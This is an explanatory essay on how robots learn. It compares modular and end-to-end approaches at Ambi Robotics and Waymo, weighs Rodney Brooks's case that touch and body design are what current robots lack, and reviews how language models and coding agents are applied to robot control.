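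A second trained network estimates how likely the suction cups are to hold at different places on the packages. The steps after that use explicit calculation. Goldberg lists inverse kinematics, motion planning and signal processing among the engineering methods that Ambi combines with learning.

| Step | Method | A way to test it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Measure distances | Trained network matches the two images | Compare with a laser scanner |
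| Choose where to grip | Trained network predicts the chance of success | Compare with how often such grips succeed |
| Find the joint angles | Inverse kinematics | Calculate the gripper's position from the angles |
| Find a path | Motion planning | Check each point on the path for collisions |

Ambi's engineers can therefore improve one step without disturbing the others. In *PRIME-1*, Satish, Mahler and Goldberg first trained a model on 20 million images from working robots by having it reconstruct one camera's view from another's. They then fine-tuned it separately for distances and for grips. Its distance estimates, checked against a laser scanner, had 19% less error than those of the network that Ambi had used in production for over six months. Its predictions of whether a grip would hold had 16% less error than those of the network then in use. A model like RT-2, which turns an image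 directly into a movement, has no separate distance estimate to check, so when it fails, it is much harder for engineers to find out whether it misjudged the distance or chose a bad place to grip.

However, both comparisons used stored images. Customers care about dropped packages, and a 16% smaller prediction error doesn't necessarily mean 16% fewer of those. Testing parts separately makes them easier to repair, but somebody still has to test the whole machine.

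Goldberg writes that Ambi's robots gathered 22 years of data in four years while sorting more than 100 million packages. The data covers about 200,000 hours of operation across many machines, so each robot averaged roughly 500 packages an hour. The robots drop a package a few times an hour, and people help when they do. Three drops an hour would be a failure rate of about 0.6%, far lower than that of published general-purpose policies, though sorting packages is a much easier job.

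By February 2026, Ambi Robotics was reporting over 250,000 hours of data and 150 million packages, and it expected to pass 500,000 hours by the end of the year. If its round numbers are right, the total had grown by only about 50,000 hours in the previous thirteen months, so the fleet would have to collect data several times as fast to meet the forecast.

Ambi has also built a stacking robot, AmbiStack, which has to fit packages together, a task Goldberg considers very different from sorting them. Evertiq's *Ambi, Pickle deliver integrated physical AI solution for logistics* (August 2026) described a deployment in which AmbiStack takes packages from another company's trailer-unloading robots. Ambi says that AmbiStack reached the market three times faster than the sorter because it could reuse existing skills. The faster launch is some support for the flywheel. But Ambi also had years of experience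 with customers and hardware by then, and it trained the stacker partly by reinforcement learning in simulation, so data from the sorters was only one possible cause of the speed.

Ambi now licenses picking, placing, inspection and item recognition as separate skills for other manufacturers' robots, and SiliconANGLE (2026) expects this licensing to bring in more data as well. PRIME-1 powers all four skills. Ambi has thus merged much of what it trains into one model, but it has not announced that it is giving up inverse kinematics or motion planning.

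### Waymo's fewer, larger models

Goldberg is less certain about Waymo, writing only that he has "been told" its success depends on a similar combination. That claim was partly right. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model with three main parts. The first quickly combines camera, lidar and radar readings to identify the objects around the car. The second, a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is technically clear. The third, a decoder, uses the outputs of the other two to predict what other road users will do and propose a trajectory for the car.

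Waymo trains its model end to end, with corrections flowing backwards through all three parts. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, who points out that "end-to-end" describes how developers train a network, which can still have modules. Most of the information passes between the parts as learned lists of numbers, but the model also produces explicit descriptions of objects and road layouts, which engineers can inspect and the simulator can use.

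A separate layer checks every proposed trajectory against traffic law and hard physical limits before the car follows it. One simple limit of this kind is stopping distance. A car moving at speed v, with a reaction time t and a braking deceleration a, needs

vt + v²/2a

A vehicle travelling at 15 metres a second that takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 7.5 + 18.75, or about 26 metres, to stop. A plan that leaves 20 metres to a stopped lorry therefore fails the check, whatever probability the network assigns it. Waymo's layer is partly trained, though, so it isn't a purely classical safeguard.

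Waymo improves its driving model in a loop that starts with another model, the Critic, which flags poor driving in the recordings. Waymo then generates better alternatives for the same situations, trains the driving model on them, and tests it in simulation before releasing it to the cars. The cars had driven well over 100 million miles without a human driver by December 2025 and more than 200 million by August 2026. Waymo now has far more data from those miles than from human drivers.

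The self-driving industry once used separate modules for pedestrians, cars and traffic lights. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls that arrangement "modular spaghetti" that nobody can maintain at scale. Waymo now prefers a few large models, so that data rather than "brittle human priors" determines what is relevant. This is close to Sutton's argument, but Waymo still uses detailed maps and refuses to give up the validation layer. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best models hallucinate, and that a car, unlike a chatbot, has no reload button.

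### Fixed assumptions and narrow data

Supporters of large end-to-end models reply that dividing a job into modules fixes assumptions about how to do it. If a grip planner can only return places for suction cups, the robot can never learn to tip a box over first, even when that would be easier and the recordings contain good examples. Tesla scrapped its old driving code after running into a similar problem. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company had liked explicit modules because they were easier to debug, but found that "codifying human values was really difficult". Wayve, a driving start-up, argues that a single network also adapts more easily to new cities.

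Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, agrees that nobody can list all the variables a good driver needs. Waymo therefore lets training determine what its modules pass to each other, which answers much of the objection. He still told Understanding AI that a single monolithic model is "wildly inadequate" for full autonomy at scale. The article suggests that both sides probably exaggerate their differences, and notes that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system". Robot developers also combine the two approaches. π0.7, for example, still relies on feedback controllers and sometimes on inverse kinematics. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, written by a former supporter of planning and modular methods, predicts that robots will keep their modules but have them trained end to end, with the divisions depending on what data is available. This seems the most likely outcome,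 and it would leave hand-written code mainly in low-level control and safety checks.

The other reply, that narrow robots collect narrow data, is harder to answer. Ambi's robots have handled 150 million packages but have never folded a sweater. One of Ambi's own experiments supports this objection. When Satish and colleagues pre-trained their distance network on public images instead of images from Ambi's robots, its error rose by 23%. They conclude that data from the job itself is important. But this also suggests that warehouse images would probably be a poor substitute for kitchen images, even for judging distance, which ought to be one of the easier skills to transfer.

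The flywheel would therefore need a long chain of jobs, each close enough to the last for skills to carry over and each with enough paying customers. So far the steps have been short. Ambi has gone from sorting packages to stacking them, and Goldberg's example for Waymo is merging onto highways. In a decade, 10,000 robots working around the clock would record 100,000 years of data, so quantity is less of a problem than it looks. But the robots would need to be doing thousands of different things, and a company that sells reliable machines for one job has little reason to arrange that. Developers of general models are also getting data without waiting for such machines to spread. When Generalist introduced GEN-1, it already had about as much data as Ambi hoped to have by the end of 2026.

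## The case that touch and the body are what is missing

Supporters of large models, of prediction and of Goldberg's flywheel disagree about where enough robot data will come from, but Rodney Brooks thinks most developers are recording the wrong data. In a September 2025 essay, he argued that human dexterity depends on touch, which video of people's hands doesn't record, so robots trained on such video won't become dexterous. He mainly criticized two humanoid makers, Figure and Tesla. Figure had just announced that it would teach its robots new skills from everyday human video, and Tesla had replaced motion-capture suits and teleoperation with workers who wear cameras on helmets and backpacks. Brooks has a commercial interest too, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he complains that investors ask why anyone would bother with them when humanoids are about to take over the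 work.

### What the earlier successes started from

The argument grew out of a dispute with Sutton. Six days after *The Bitter Lesson* appeared in 2019, Brooks replied that image labelling, one of its examples, relied on a network whose structure people had designed. In 2025 he extended the reply to speech recognition and language models. He argues that training worked in all three cases because engineers had first built a front end to convert the raw signal into a form that kept what mattered.

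A speech system might sample the microphone's signal 16,000 times a second and boost the high frequencies that distinguish consonants. It would then cut the signal into 25-millisecond frames and measure the energy of each frame in different frequency bands. Much of this comes from telephone engineering, which established how far a voice could be compressed before the listener stopped understanding it. For images, software arranges the camera's stream of numbers into a grid, so that neighbouring points stay neighbours. A convolutional network then applies the same small filters everywhere on the grid, which lets it recognise a cat anywhere in the picture. Kunihiko Fukushima based that design on studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. Language models start from writing, which a program splits into words and word fragments from a vocabulary of about 50,000.

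People developed these technologies so that someone in another place or at a later time could hear, see or read the original. Brooks points out that there is no established way to record what a hand feels and play it back to another person. He calls it "probably dumb" to think that anyone can teach a machine dexterity without such a method.

### Lighting a match with numb fingers

The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. They differ in whether they respond to steady pressure or to changes, and in how large an area of skin they cover. One kind, the Meissner corpuscle, picks up the faint vibration of an object that is starting to slip. Sensors in the muscles and tendons detect stretch and force.

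Brooks cites two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and she takes about four times as long. She repeatedly fails to pick up a match and fumbles to turn it the right way round, although she can still see it and feel the rest of her hand.

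A roboticist who signed as Oliver commented under the essay that the videos are less convincing than they look. He argued that the woman had decades of practice with touch and none without it, unlike a robot that has only ever had cameras, and she still found a new method in about 20 seconds. He otherwise agreed with the essay, but added that his group's robot hands can manipulate objects for long periods without any sensing, because their soft material adapts to the object. Another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires, and that without touch nobody can reach into a bag and pull out the right object without looking. The bag is a better example than the match of a task that needs touch, because a camera doesn't help inside a bag.

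### Does learning need a hand-built front end?

To show that learning would have failed without front ends, Brooks would need comparable projects that lacked one and failed for that reason. His three examples all succeeded with one. His image example has also become weaker, because many vision models no longer use convolution. π0.7's encoder learns how the parts of a picture relate, so people now design much less of the front end. The readings from an array of pressure sensors already form a grid, like the pixels in an image.

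Brooks recalls that researchers had expected a machine would need some experience of the world to handle language. Language models showed that they were wrong, and Brooks and others who doubt that cameras are enough for robots could be wrong in the same way.

The claim about recording is harder to answer, because a network can't learn from information that its data doesn't contain. But the claim depends on how well touch can be recorded, and the technology for that has improved. *TouchScale* (2026) contains 500 hours of people handling objects, recorded with cameras and with gloves that each have 880 pressure points. *FTP-1* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pools about 3,000 hours of human and robot recordings from 21 kinds of touch sensor.

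This is still less than 1% of the hours of human video used to train GR00T 2. A whole *TouchScale* glove has fewer sensing points than one human fingertip, and it measures only pressure straight into the skin, so it misses the sideways pull of an object that is about to slip. *EgoTac* (2026) tries to make up for the shortage by training a model on glove recordings to predict touch from ordinary first-person video. That will be difficult in cases like one from *OPENTOUCH* (2025), where a hand looks nearly the same in several frames but pushes hard enough to move a chair in only one.

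### The humanoid Olympics

Brooks took some of his evidence from Benjie Holson, then a colleague at his company. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, Holson set 15 everyday tasks, with a bronze, silver and gold in each of five events. The harder tasks were meant to require new techniques. Holson thought robots generally lacked force feedback at the wrist, fine control of the fingers and a sense of touch, and were precise only to within one to three centimetres. Brooks quoted this list of shortcomings in full and agreed with it.

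About three months later, Physical Intelligence had done most of the tasks. Its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes fine-tuning a model based on π0.6, with less than nine hours of new data for most tasks. Holson says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he visited the company and learned its robots had no force sensing. He had thought turning a key and spreading peanut butter would require it.

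Other teams claimed a few of the remaining tasks. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Xingdong Era used robot hands to peel an orange without a tool. The unclaimed tasks are those that Holson's *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics* listed as still open in January 2026.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: IHMC Robotics | Self-closing push door: unclaimed | Self-closing pull door: Physical Intelligence |
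| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Hang up a dress shirt: unclaimed |
| Tools | Clean a window: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Use a key: Physical Intelligence, with two grippers |
| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog poop bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange: Xingdong Era |
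| Wet work | Wipe a counter: Physical Intelligence | Clean peanut butter off the gripper: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

(News reports credit Physical Intelligence with either 10 or 11 tasks. The extra one is the orange, which its robot peeled with a metal tool, against the rules.)

Holson argues that a camera on the wrist, close to the fingers, can partly replace a force sensor. When the robot presses a knife into bread, the rubber fingers bend and the bread squashes, and the policy can learn from the picture how hard to press. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) supports this with evidence that the reverse substitution can also work. Adding wrist cameras to a camera-only policy raised its success substantially, and adding touch sensors instead worked about as well or better on tasks with a lot of contact.

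These results count against Brooks more than the robot's performance might suggest. It succeeded only 52% of the time on average, and Understanding AI (2026) notes that it took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks. But Brooks was arguing that current methods would not learn the tasks at all, and when a reader asked whether slow robots might still be useful, he replied that his argument wasn't about speed. He had singled out two tasks from Holson's list. A robot without touch has now done one of them, cleaning peanut butter off its own hand, but nobody had done the other, the dress shirt, by January.

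However, Physical Intelligence trained its robot by teleoperation, so its success doesn't show that video of people would have been enough. The skills are also narrow. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, note that the robot turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had learned those particular locks. Brooks has warned that people who see a robot do one thing well assume it is as generally competent as a person.

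Holson's second set of 15 tasks is harder and includes catching an egg, hammering a nail and putting a cover on a duvet. In September 2026, Understanding AI found no announced solution to any of the 15. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) reported that humanoids that broke sprint records at a competition in August struggled to hammer nails.

### Policies with and without touch

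Touch can greatly improve a robot's performance even on tasks it can do without touch. Several recent experiments compare robots with and without it. In *T-Rex*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a model for a two-armed robot whose hands have 22 joints each and sense force and surface deformation at the fingers. Without touch, the model's average success rate on six delicate tasks fell from 65% to 42%. In *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared policies built on π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model. *Feeling the Unexpected* (2026) also started from π0.5. *VT-WAM* (2026) added touch to a world action model, so that the model also predicts how the sensor's surface will deform. *Learning Tactile-Aware Hand Representations from Human Hand-Object Interaction Data* (2026) used ALOHA's training method.

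| Experiment | Tasks | Cameras only | Cameras and touch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues | Six, including opening a lock and screwing in a light bulb | 42% | 65% |
| Yuan and colleagues | Five, including twisting a cap and wiping a dish | 45% | 62.5% |
| Yang and colleagues | Sort balls, insert a USB plug, wipe a board, move chips | 50% | 76% |
| *Feeling the Unexpected* | Five, including screwing in a light bulb | 28% | 63% |
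| *VT-WAM* | Six, including inserting a plug and swiping a card | 45% | 72% |
| *Learning Tactile-Aware Hand Representations from Human Hand-Object Interaction Data* | Separate stacked cups, slide out one card | 34% | 50% |

Niu and colleagues ran one of the best-controlled comparisons, because their models with and without touch had the same basic design. In some of the others, the model with touch also had a different design or more training. All these teams chose tasks where they expected touch to matter, so the gains are weak evidence about whether touch would help with folding towels. Yuan and colleagues were surprised to find that a camera-only policy lifted a simulated bottle 97% of the time.

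*TacO* (2026) shows how touch helps a robot lift objects of different weights. A camera can't tell a full container from an empty one that looks the same. If the demonstrators closed the gripper to 50 millimetres for the heavy one and 60 for the light one, a camera-only policy trained on squared error would choose 55, which is too loose for the heavy one. The camera-only policies did tend to choose an average width, while the policies with touch learned separate widths. Touch also helps when an object blocks the camera's view. In *Touch begins where vision ends* (2025), touch was indispensable for swiping a card because the card hid the machine.

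But adding touch can make a policy worse. When Niu and colleagues fed touch readings directly into π0.5, its average success on 12 tasks fell from 17% to 6%. In *Feeling the Unexpected*, processing the touch signal with a standard image network lowered success at screwing in a light bulb from 28% to 16%. Training the touch encoder beforehand usually fixes this. In *WiTac* (2026), this training raised average success from 54% to 66%.

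This is the best experimental support for Brooks's view that touch needs a front end. But these front ends are mostly trained on data rather than copied from the nervous system, so Sutton could also cite the result. A simple front end may be enough. *SimpleTouch* (2026) reached 77.5% on six tasks with 50 demonstrations each, using a pretrained touch encoder but no earlier training in controlling a robot by touch.

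Niu and colleagues' results also suggest that video of hands is incomplete data rather than the wrong data. They pretrained their model on 22,889 hours of first-person human video, which contained no touch data, before adding 100 hours of robot data with touch. Average success on the six tasks was 65% with the video and 34% without it. The video therefore contributed at least as much as the touch sensors did.

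### Touch in training only

If touch mostly teaches a policy how to move, the robot may not need touch sensors once it is working. Yang and colleagues trained a "teacher" policy with cameras and touch, then trained a "student" that had only cameras to imitate it. Both use flow matching, so the main part of the student's loss is

L = ‖v_student(A(τ), o) − v_teacher(A(τ), o, u)‖²

where A(τ) is a partly noisy movement, o is what the cameras and joint sensors record, and u is the touch reading. The student therefore learns the teacher's average answer for each picture. If the picture shows how hard the fingers are pressing, the student can match the teacher. If the same picture goes with several different touch readings, it can't.

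In 80 attempts on the four real tasks, an ordinary camera-only policy succeeded 40 times, the teacher 61 times and the student 58 times. On these tasks, most of the benefit of touch could be recovered from the images. Companies could therefore build cheaper robots without touch sensors, but someone would still have to record touch data for training. Live touch also helped when the images were poor. When the camera images were at half brightness, the teacher's success rate fell by 2.5 percentage points, the student's by 6.25 and the ordinary policy's by 11.25.

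### Sensors and hands

Touch sensors remain much less mature than cameras. Holson calls them worse, more expensive and delicate. GelSight Mini, a common type, films a soft pad from behind as it deforms, so it has to be fairly bulky. *ContactBench 1.0* (2026) could not use it for two tasks because it was too large and covers only the fingertip. On another task, threading a nut onto a screw, the back of the gripper's finger, which had no sensor, kept hitting the object. Niu and colleagues report distorted readings, calibration that varies between devices and no dense sensing in the palm.

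Different sensors also produce different kinds of data, such as images, grids of pressures or a few force readings. Yuan and colleagues handle this by sorting every reading into one of 24 slots, mostly by the part of the hand it comes from. After pretraining in this format and fine-tuning on two sensors new to it, their model averaged 47% on three tasks, against 15% for the camera-only policy. Their format is the closest anyone has come to the common recording format that Brooks says is missing.

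Robots' hands limit them in ways that training cannot fix. Physical Intelligence did not attempt the dress shirt because its gripper is too wide to fit inside the sleeve. Designers have built many hands with jointed fingers, but Brooks says none has been strong, tough and long-lasting enough for industry. The German manufacturer Schunk instead sells more than 1,000 varieties of two-finger gripper. The newer hands in these experiments have done delicate work in laboratories, but that doesn't yet show they would last in industrial use.

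### Plans that touch adjusts

Brooks also thinks developers are wrong to train policies, which only react to what the robot senses now. He suggests that people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, so a robot would have to learn both how to plan and how touch should change the plan.

Brooks's criticism fits the simplest policies better than current ones. An action chunk is already a short plan, and π0.7 also receives a subtask and pictures of the next goal. Niu and colleagues come close to what Brooks asks for. Their model removes the noise from each chunk of 16 movements in ten steps. The first six steps run once per chunk and use the cameras to produce a rough plan. The last four use touch, and the robot repeats them with new readings after every four movements. These updates raised average success from 60% to 65%, a difference small enough to be chance. Updating movements by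 touch is a sensible idea, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that touch helps at all.

### Standing near a walking robot

Brooks's other argument is about legs. Humans walk with springy tendons that store energy from one step to the next. Most humanoids are stiff, and stay upright by using powerful motors to move their legs very quickly when they start to tip. If the robot falls anyway, its legs are still moving fast, and switching off the motors doesn't remove the legs' kinetic energy.

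Small humanoids may seem safe, but the danger grows quickly with size. If a robot's dimensions all increase by a factor s, its mass increases by s³, so Brooks calculates that a robot twice as tall needs eight times the energy. That is probably too low. Energy is force times distance, and the distances also double, so for the same acceleration

E ∝ mass × acceleration × distance ∝ s³ × 1 × s = s⁴

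which makes it 16 times. He advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot.

Companies act as if he is right. Understanding AI reports that Agility Robotics keeps its working humanoids in enclosures, although it plans to let them work near people by making them slow down or stop when someone approaches. Some of Agility's robots once began to collapse when they crouched, because thousands of steps had flexed a circuit board until a cable came loose. 1X, which wants to put humanoids in homes, has made its robot light and yielding, but won't accept families with young children in its test programme. A wheeled base largely avoids the problem, though it can't climb stairs. The danger is therefore an argument against a particular kind of body, and a general-purpose robot brain could run on a safer one.

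Brooks expects companies to reach the same conclusion. He predicts that in fifteen years there will be plenty of "humanoids", but with wheels, one to three arms, and often two-finger grippers or suction cups. Some will have extra eyes in their hands. He expects different designs to do different jobs, and a lot of the money spent on today's humanoids to have disappeared. This forecast is hard to prove wrong because it allows the meaning of "humanoid" to change.

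He also made a firmer forecast that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Rivière and Denain report that the battery maker CATL already uses humanoids to plug flexible cables into battery packs, and that it claims 99% reliability at human speed. If those robots are profitable, this forecast is already wrong.

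## Do chatbot models and methods carry over to robot control?

Brooks accepts that large-scale training worked for language but doubts that it will produce dexterous hands. Whether he is right depends partly on what developers take from chatbots. They can use an existing language model unchanged to plan tasks or write control programs, or train it further on robot data, as they do with VLAs. They can also take only the training method and train a large new network from scratch on a huge amount of recorded robot data.

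### SayCan: choosing the next skill

A language model asked for help with a spilled drink might suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no use to a robot that can't operate one. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, therefore let Google's PaLM language model choose only from a list of skills the robot had already learned, such as "find a sponge" or "go to the table". Their system, SayCan, picks the skill π with the highest value of

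p(ℓ_π | i) × p(c_π | s, ℓ_π)

Here i is the person's instruction, ℓ_π is a short description of the skill, s is the current situation and c_π means the robot completes the skill. The first factor measures the skill's usefulness as the probability that the language model gives to its description as the next step. The second is the chance that the robot would succeed if it tried the skill now. A separate network, trained by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, estimates this chance from the camera image.

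Suppose the sponge is out of view. The language model might give "pick up the sponge" a probability of 0.5 and "find a sponge" 0.3. But the robot has perhaps a 5% chance of picking up a sponge it can't see and a 90% chance of finding one. Multiplying the two gives 0.025 for picking up the sponge and 0.27 for finding one, so the robot looks for the sponge first. (The project page for *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* shows this case, without these numbers.) The software then adds the chosen skill to the prompt and scores the whole list again, until "done" scores highest.

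Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen. It chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of them and carried out 74%. Without its estimate of whether the robot could carry out each skill, only 67% of the plans were correct. In a real office kitchen, SayCan planned 81% of the instructions correctly but carried out only 60%. The gap was larger for the 21 requests involving drawers, all of which it planned correctly but only a third of which it completed.

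Replacing a weaker language model with PaLM had raised the robot's execution success rate from 61% to 74%, but even a perfect planner can't do much with unreliable skills. If a plan needs six skills that each work 90% of the time, the robot will finish it only 53% of the time. People also had to train every skill on the list, and the planner got little information when a skill failed. *Maybe Data Really is All You Need* recalls that SayCan's skills worked only in certain contexts and didn't chain together well, and that the robot drove to hard-coded locations.

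### Agents that write robot code

In 2026 the idea returned as "agentic robotics", which Docca describes as using frontier agents to create interpretable code for robots. The agent now writes a program instead of choosing from a list of trained skills. The program calls functions for object recognition, inverse kinematics and motion planning, and the agent runs it, reads the errors and tries again. This is the classical pipeline, except that a language model writes the code instead of an engineer. Goldberg is a senior author of one of the main studies.

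*CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on seven simulated tasks, such as stacking cubes and inserting a peg. The models did best with high-level functions that people had written for them, and their success rate fell as the researchers removed these and left only basic ones. None of the models matched programs written by seven of the researchers, which succeeded 88.5% of the time. The comparison favored the researchers, because they could debug their programs while the models had only one attempt.

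Most models did better when given their programs' output and error messages. Adding camera images made them worse, but adding a second model's written description of what had changed in the scene helped. Fu and colleagues combined these descriptions with nine reusable functions collected from successful programs and several drafts written in parallel. The resulting agent matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks. On a separate task, picking up a radio, the agent succeeded 56% of the time and the human-written program 36%, because the agent moved the robot to get a better view when the robot had driven too close.

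They also compared this agent with VLAs on LIBERO-PRO, which takes a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks and either swaps the objects' positions or changes the instruction. The agent and π0.5, a VLA, both did poorly. When the instruction changed, the agent's success rate averaged 16% and π0.5's less than 1%. When the objects moved, π0.5 averaged 25% and the agent 20%. The agent was much better at interpreting new instructions but no better at carrying out familiar ones.

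Fu and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) tested eight newer agents on 456 hard tasks in simulation. GPT-6 Astra, working through OpenAI's coding tool Codex, solved 34% when it had only the robot's sensors and, on most tasks, no way to start again. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 25% and Gemini 4 Argon 24%. These figures probably understate what the agents can do on ordinary tasks, because the researchers left out most tasks that a screening model could already solve. The software around the model also affects the results, and GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 22% when it ran in Anthropic's Claude Code instead of Codex.

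GPT-6 Astra did far better with full access to the simulator. To find out which parts of that access mattered, Wang and colleagues added them one at a time on the 391 tasks that allowed the comparison.

| What GPT-6 Astra could use | Success |
|---|---|
| Robot's sensors only | 28% |
| Sensors and the exact state of every object | 45% |
| Sensors and unlimited restarts | 53% |
| Sensors, exact states and unlimited restarts | 68% |
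| Full access to the simulator | 77% |

Coding agents are good at software partly because a failed run usually does no harm and they can start again. A robot that drops an egg can't go back to before the mistake. Restarts mattered most for steps that needed precision, such as fitting parts together. Of 91 such steps that GPT-6 Astra had failed, another attempt under almost the same conditions solved 19%, an attempt with the objects' exact states solved 21%, and one with restarts solved 36%. Knowing the exact states barely helped, so poor vision can't be the main problem with these steps. The agent seems to need practice with how the parts respond, although some of the gain from restarts must come from having more tries.

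Better tools can make up for part of this weakness. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026), one agent writes tools that each perform a complete motion, and another decides which to use. Across five simulated tasks, this approach succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 18% for agents that controlled the robot's fingertips directly. Looking again after every motion was important. Two agents that did so succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 24% for a program written in advance with the same tools. The system also ran on a real two-armed robot, where its tasks included folding cloth and playing tic-tac-toe against a person.

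*Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026) used GPT-6 Astra to turn a few demonstrations into skills that it could test, store and reuse, without training any network on the new task. The system reached 99.9% on LIBERO, but one trained policy scored the same, so LIBERO is no longer a hard test. On LIBERO-Plus, a version with changed cameras, lighting and layouts, it averaged 92.4%, against 89.7% for the best trained policy in the comparison. Separate planners, controllers or trained policies still carry out the movements, as they also do when an agent runs skills through GR00T 2's interface. The high scores therefore show that a language model can organise those components very well, but not that it can replace them.

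### What RT-2 took from the web

*RT-2* went further than SayCan by training a vision-language model to produce the robot's movements itself. Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) trained the model on a mix of its original web data and robot recordings, with the recordings making up between half and two-thirds of the mix. They kept the web data so that the model would not forget what it had learned from it, a method they call co-fine-tuning.

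RT-2 and RT-1, an earlier policy trained on the same robot data but without a vision-language model, did equally well on familiar tasks, succeeding a little over 90% of the time. With new objects, backgrounds and surroundings, RT-2 averaged 62% and RT-1 32%. The gap was wider for commands that used ideas missing from the robot data, such as moving a banana to the sum of two plus one, or a can to a picture of a celebrity. The best version of RT-2 succeeded on 60% of these and RT-1 on 17%.

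RT-2's largest version has 55 billion parameters and RT-1 has only 35 million, so size could explain some of this. A further experiment kept the size fixed at 5 billion. The network scored 9% in unfamiliar conditions when it started from random parameters, and 42% when it started from the VLM and trained only on robot data. Keeping the web data in the training mix raised that to 44%. In the 55-billion version, keeping the web data raised the score from 52% to 63%. The VLM's trained parameters therefore helped a lot. But the network that started from random parameters did worse than even RT-1, which suggests that Google's robot dataset was too small to train such a large network from scratch.

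RT-2 learned no new movements from the web data, the weakness that supporters of world action models point to. The robot was poor at grasping objects by the handle, wiping with a towel and folding. In a test of pushing objects around a table, it went to the pen it had been told to push, but the pen rolled off the edge. Brohan and colleagues had not expected web data to supply movements, and they attributed the limit to the robot data, which contained only a few kinds of skill.

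### Which extra data helps, and what robot training erases

RT-2 mixed in one broad kind of web data. *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies* (Lin, Arora and colleagues, Robotics: Science and Systems 2026) compared several kinds of data under the same conditions. The team, mostly from Toyota Research Institute, started with a VLM of about 3 billion parameters and 523 hours of recordings from the robot they wanted to control. They trained 89 policies, varying the data they added, and tested them in 58,000 simulated attempts and 2,835 real ones.

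| Data added to the robot's own recordings | Effect on new tasks and conditions |
|---|---|
| Images with questions and answers about objects and space | Helped |
| Written descriptions of the robot's own movements | Helped, more so when an AI model wrote them than when a template did |
| 1,150 hours of recordings from other robot setups | Helped, mainly before training on the target robot |
| Human video with AI-written descriptions | Helped, especially with unfamiliar objects |
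| Human video converted into movement tokens | Helped only when the target robot had little data |
| The robot's own movements converted into tokens | No significant benefit |

Combining all the useful kinds of added training data produced the best policy, which succeeded on 72.6% of the simulated tasks missing from its training. Three of the four most useful additions paired language with pictures or recordings. But none of the additions significantly changed performance on tasks the robot had already trained on, the same pattern as with RT-2.

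The "unseen" tasks also used familiar objects in familiar settings. They tested whether the robot could tell fruit from vegetables, put several things away in order, or combine skills it had learned separately. A general-purpose robot would need all of these abilities, but they mostly require better understanding rather than new ways of moving.

Physical Intelligence trains π0.7's backbone to predict FAST tokens, but Lin and colleagues found that training on FAST tokens made their policies worse at new tasks (last row of the table). They think their dataset may be too small for the method, because adding recordings from other robots made the decline smaller. That is plausible, since π0 alone was trained on about 10,000 hours of demonstrations, but nobody has tested it by varying only the amount of data.

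The longer version of *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies* also tests how the training affects the VLM itself. The team removed the VLM from the finished policies and ran it on ordinary benchmarks for questions about images. The VLM trained on robot data alone had lost "all ability to generate language", while the one whose training included images and text did better than the original VLM on most of the benchmarks. The policy trained on robot data alone was also the worst at new tasks.

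We can't tell from this result exactly how much knowledge the network lost, because a network that can't produce a sentence will fail these benchmarks even if it still recognises objects. The damaged policy still did the tasks it had trained on. But it did lose knowledge, and developers know how to prevent much of that loss by keeping images and text in the training data or by blocking gradients as Driess and colleagues did.

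### Starting from random parameters

Although VLMs are useful, Generalist did without one and trained almost all of GEN-1 from scratch. The company regarded VLMs as a crutch for developers who lack robot data, and it wanted complete control of its model. It could design the network, the training and the way the model runs for physical interaction, rather than inherit design decisions that were made for answering questions about pictures.

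The essay also claims there is growing evidence that "training from scratch always wins" with enough data and computation. "Always" is too strong, because the essay reports no experiment of its own comparing training from scratch with starting from a pretrained model, and in RT-2's experiment the model trained from scratch performed worse by 9% to 42%. However, RT-2 had only about 130,000 robot episodes. Pretraining should matter less as the amount of robot data grows, so the essay's claim and RT-2's result could each be right at their own scale.

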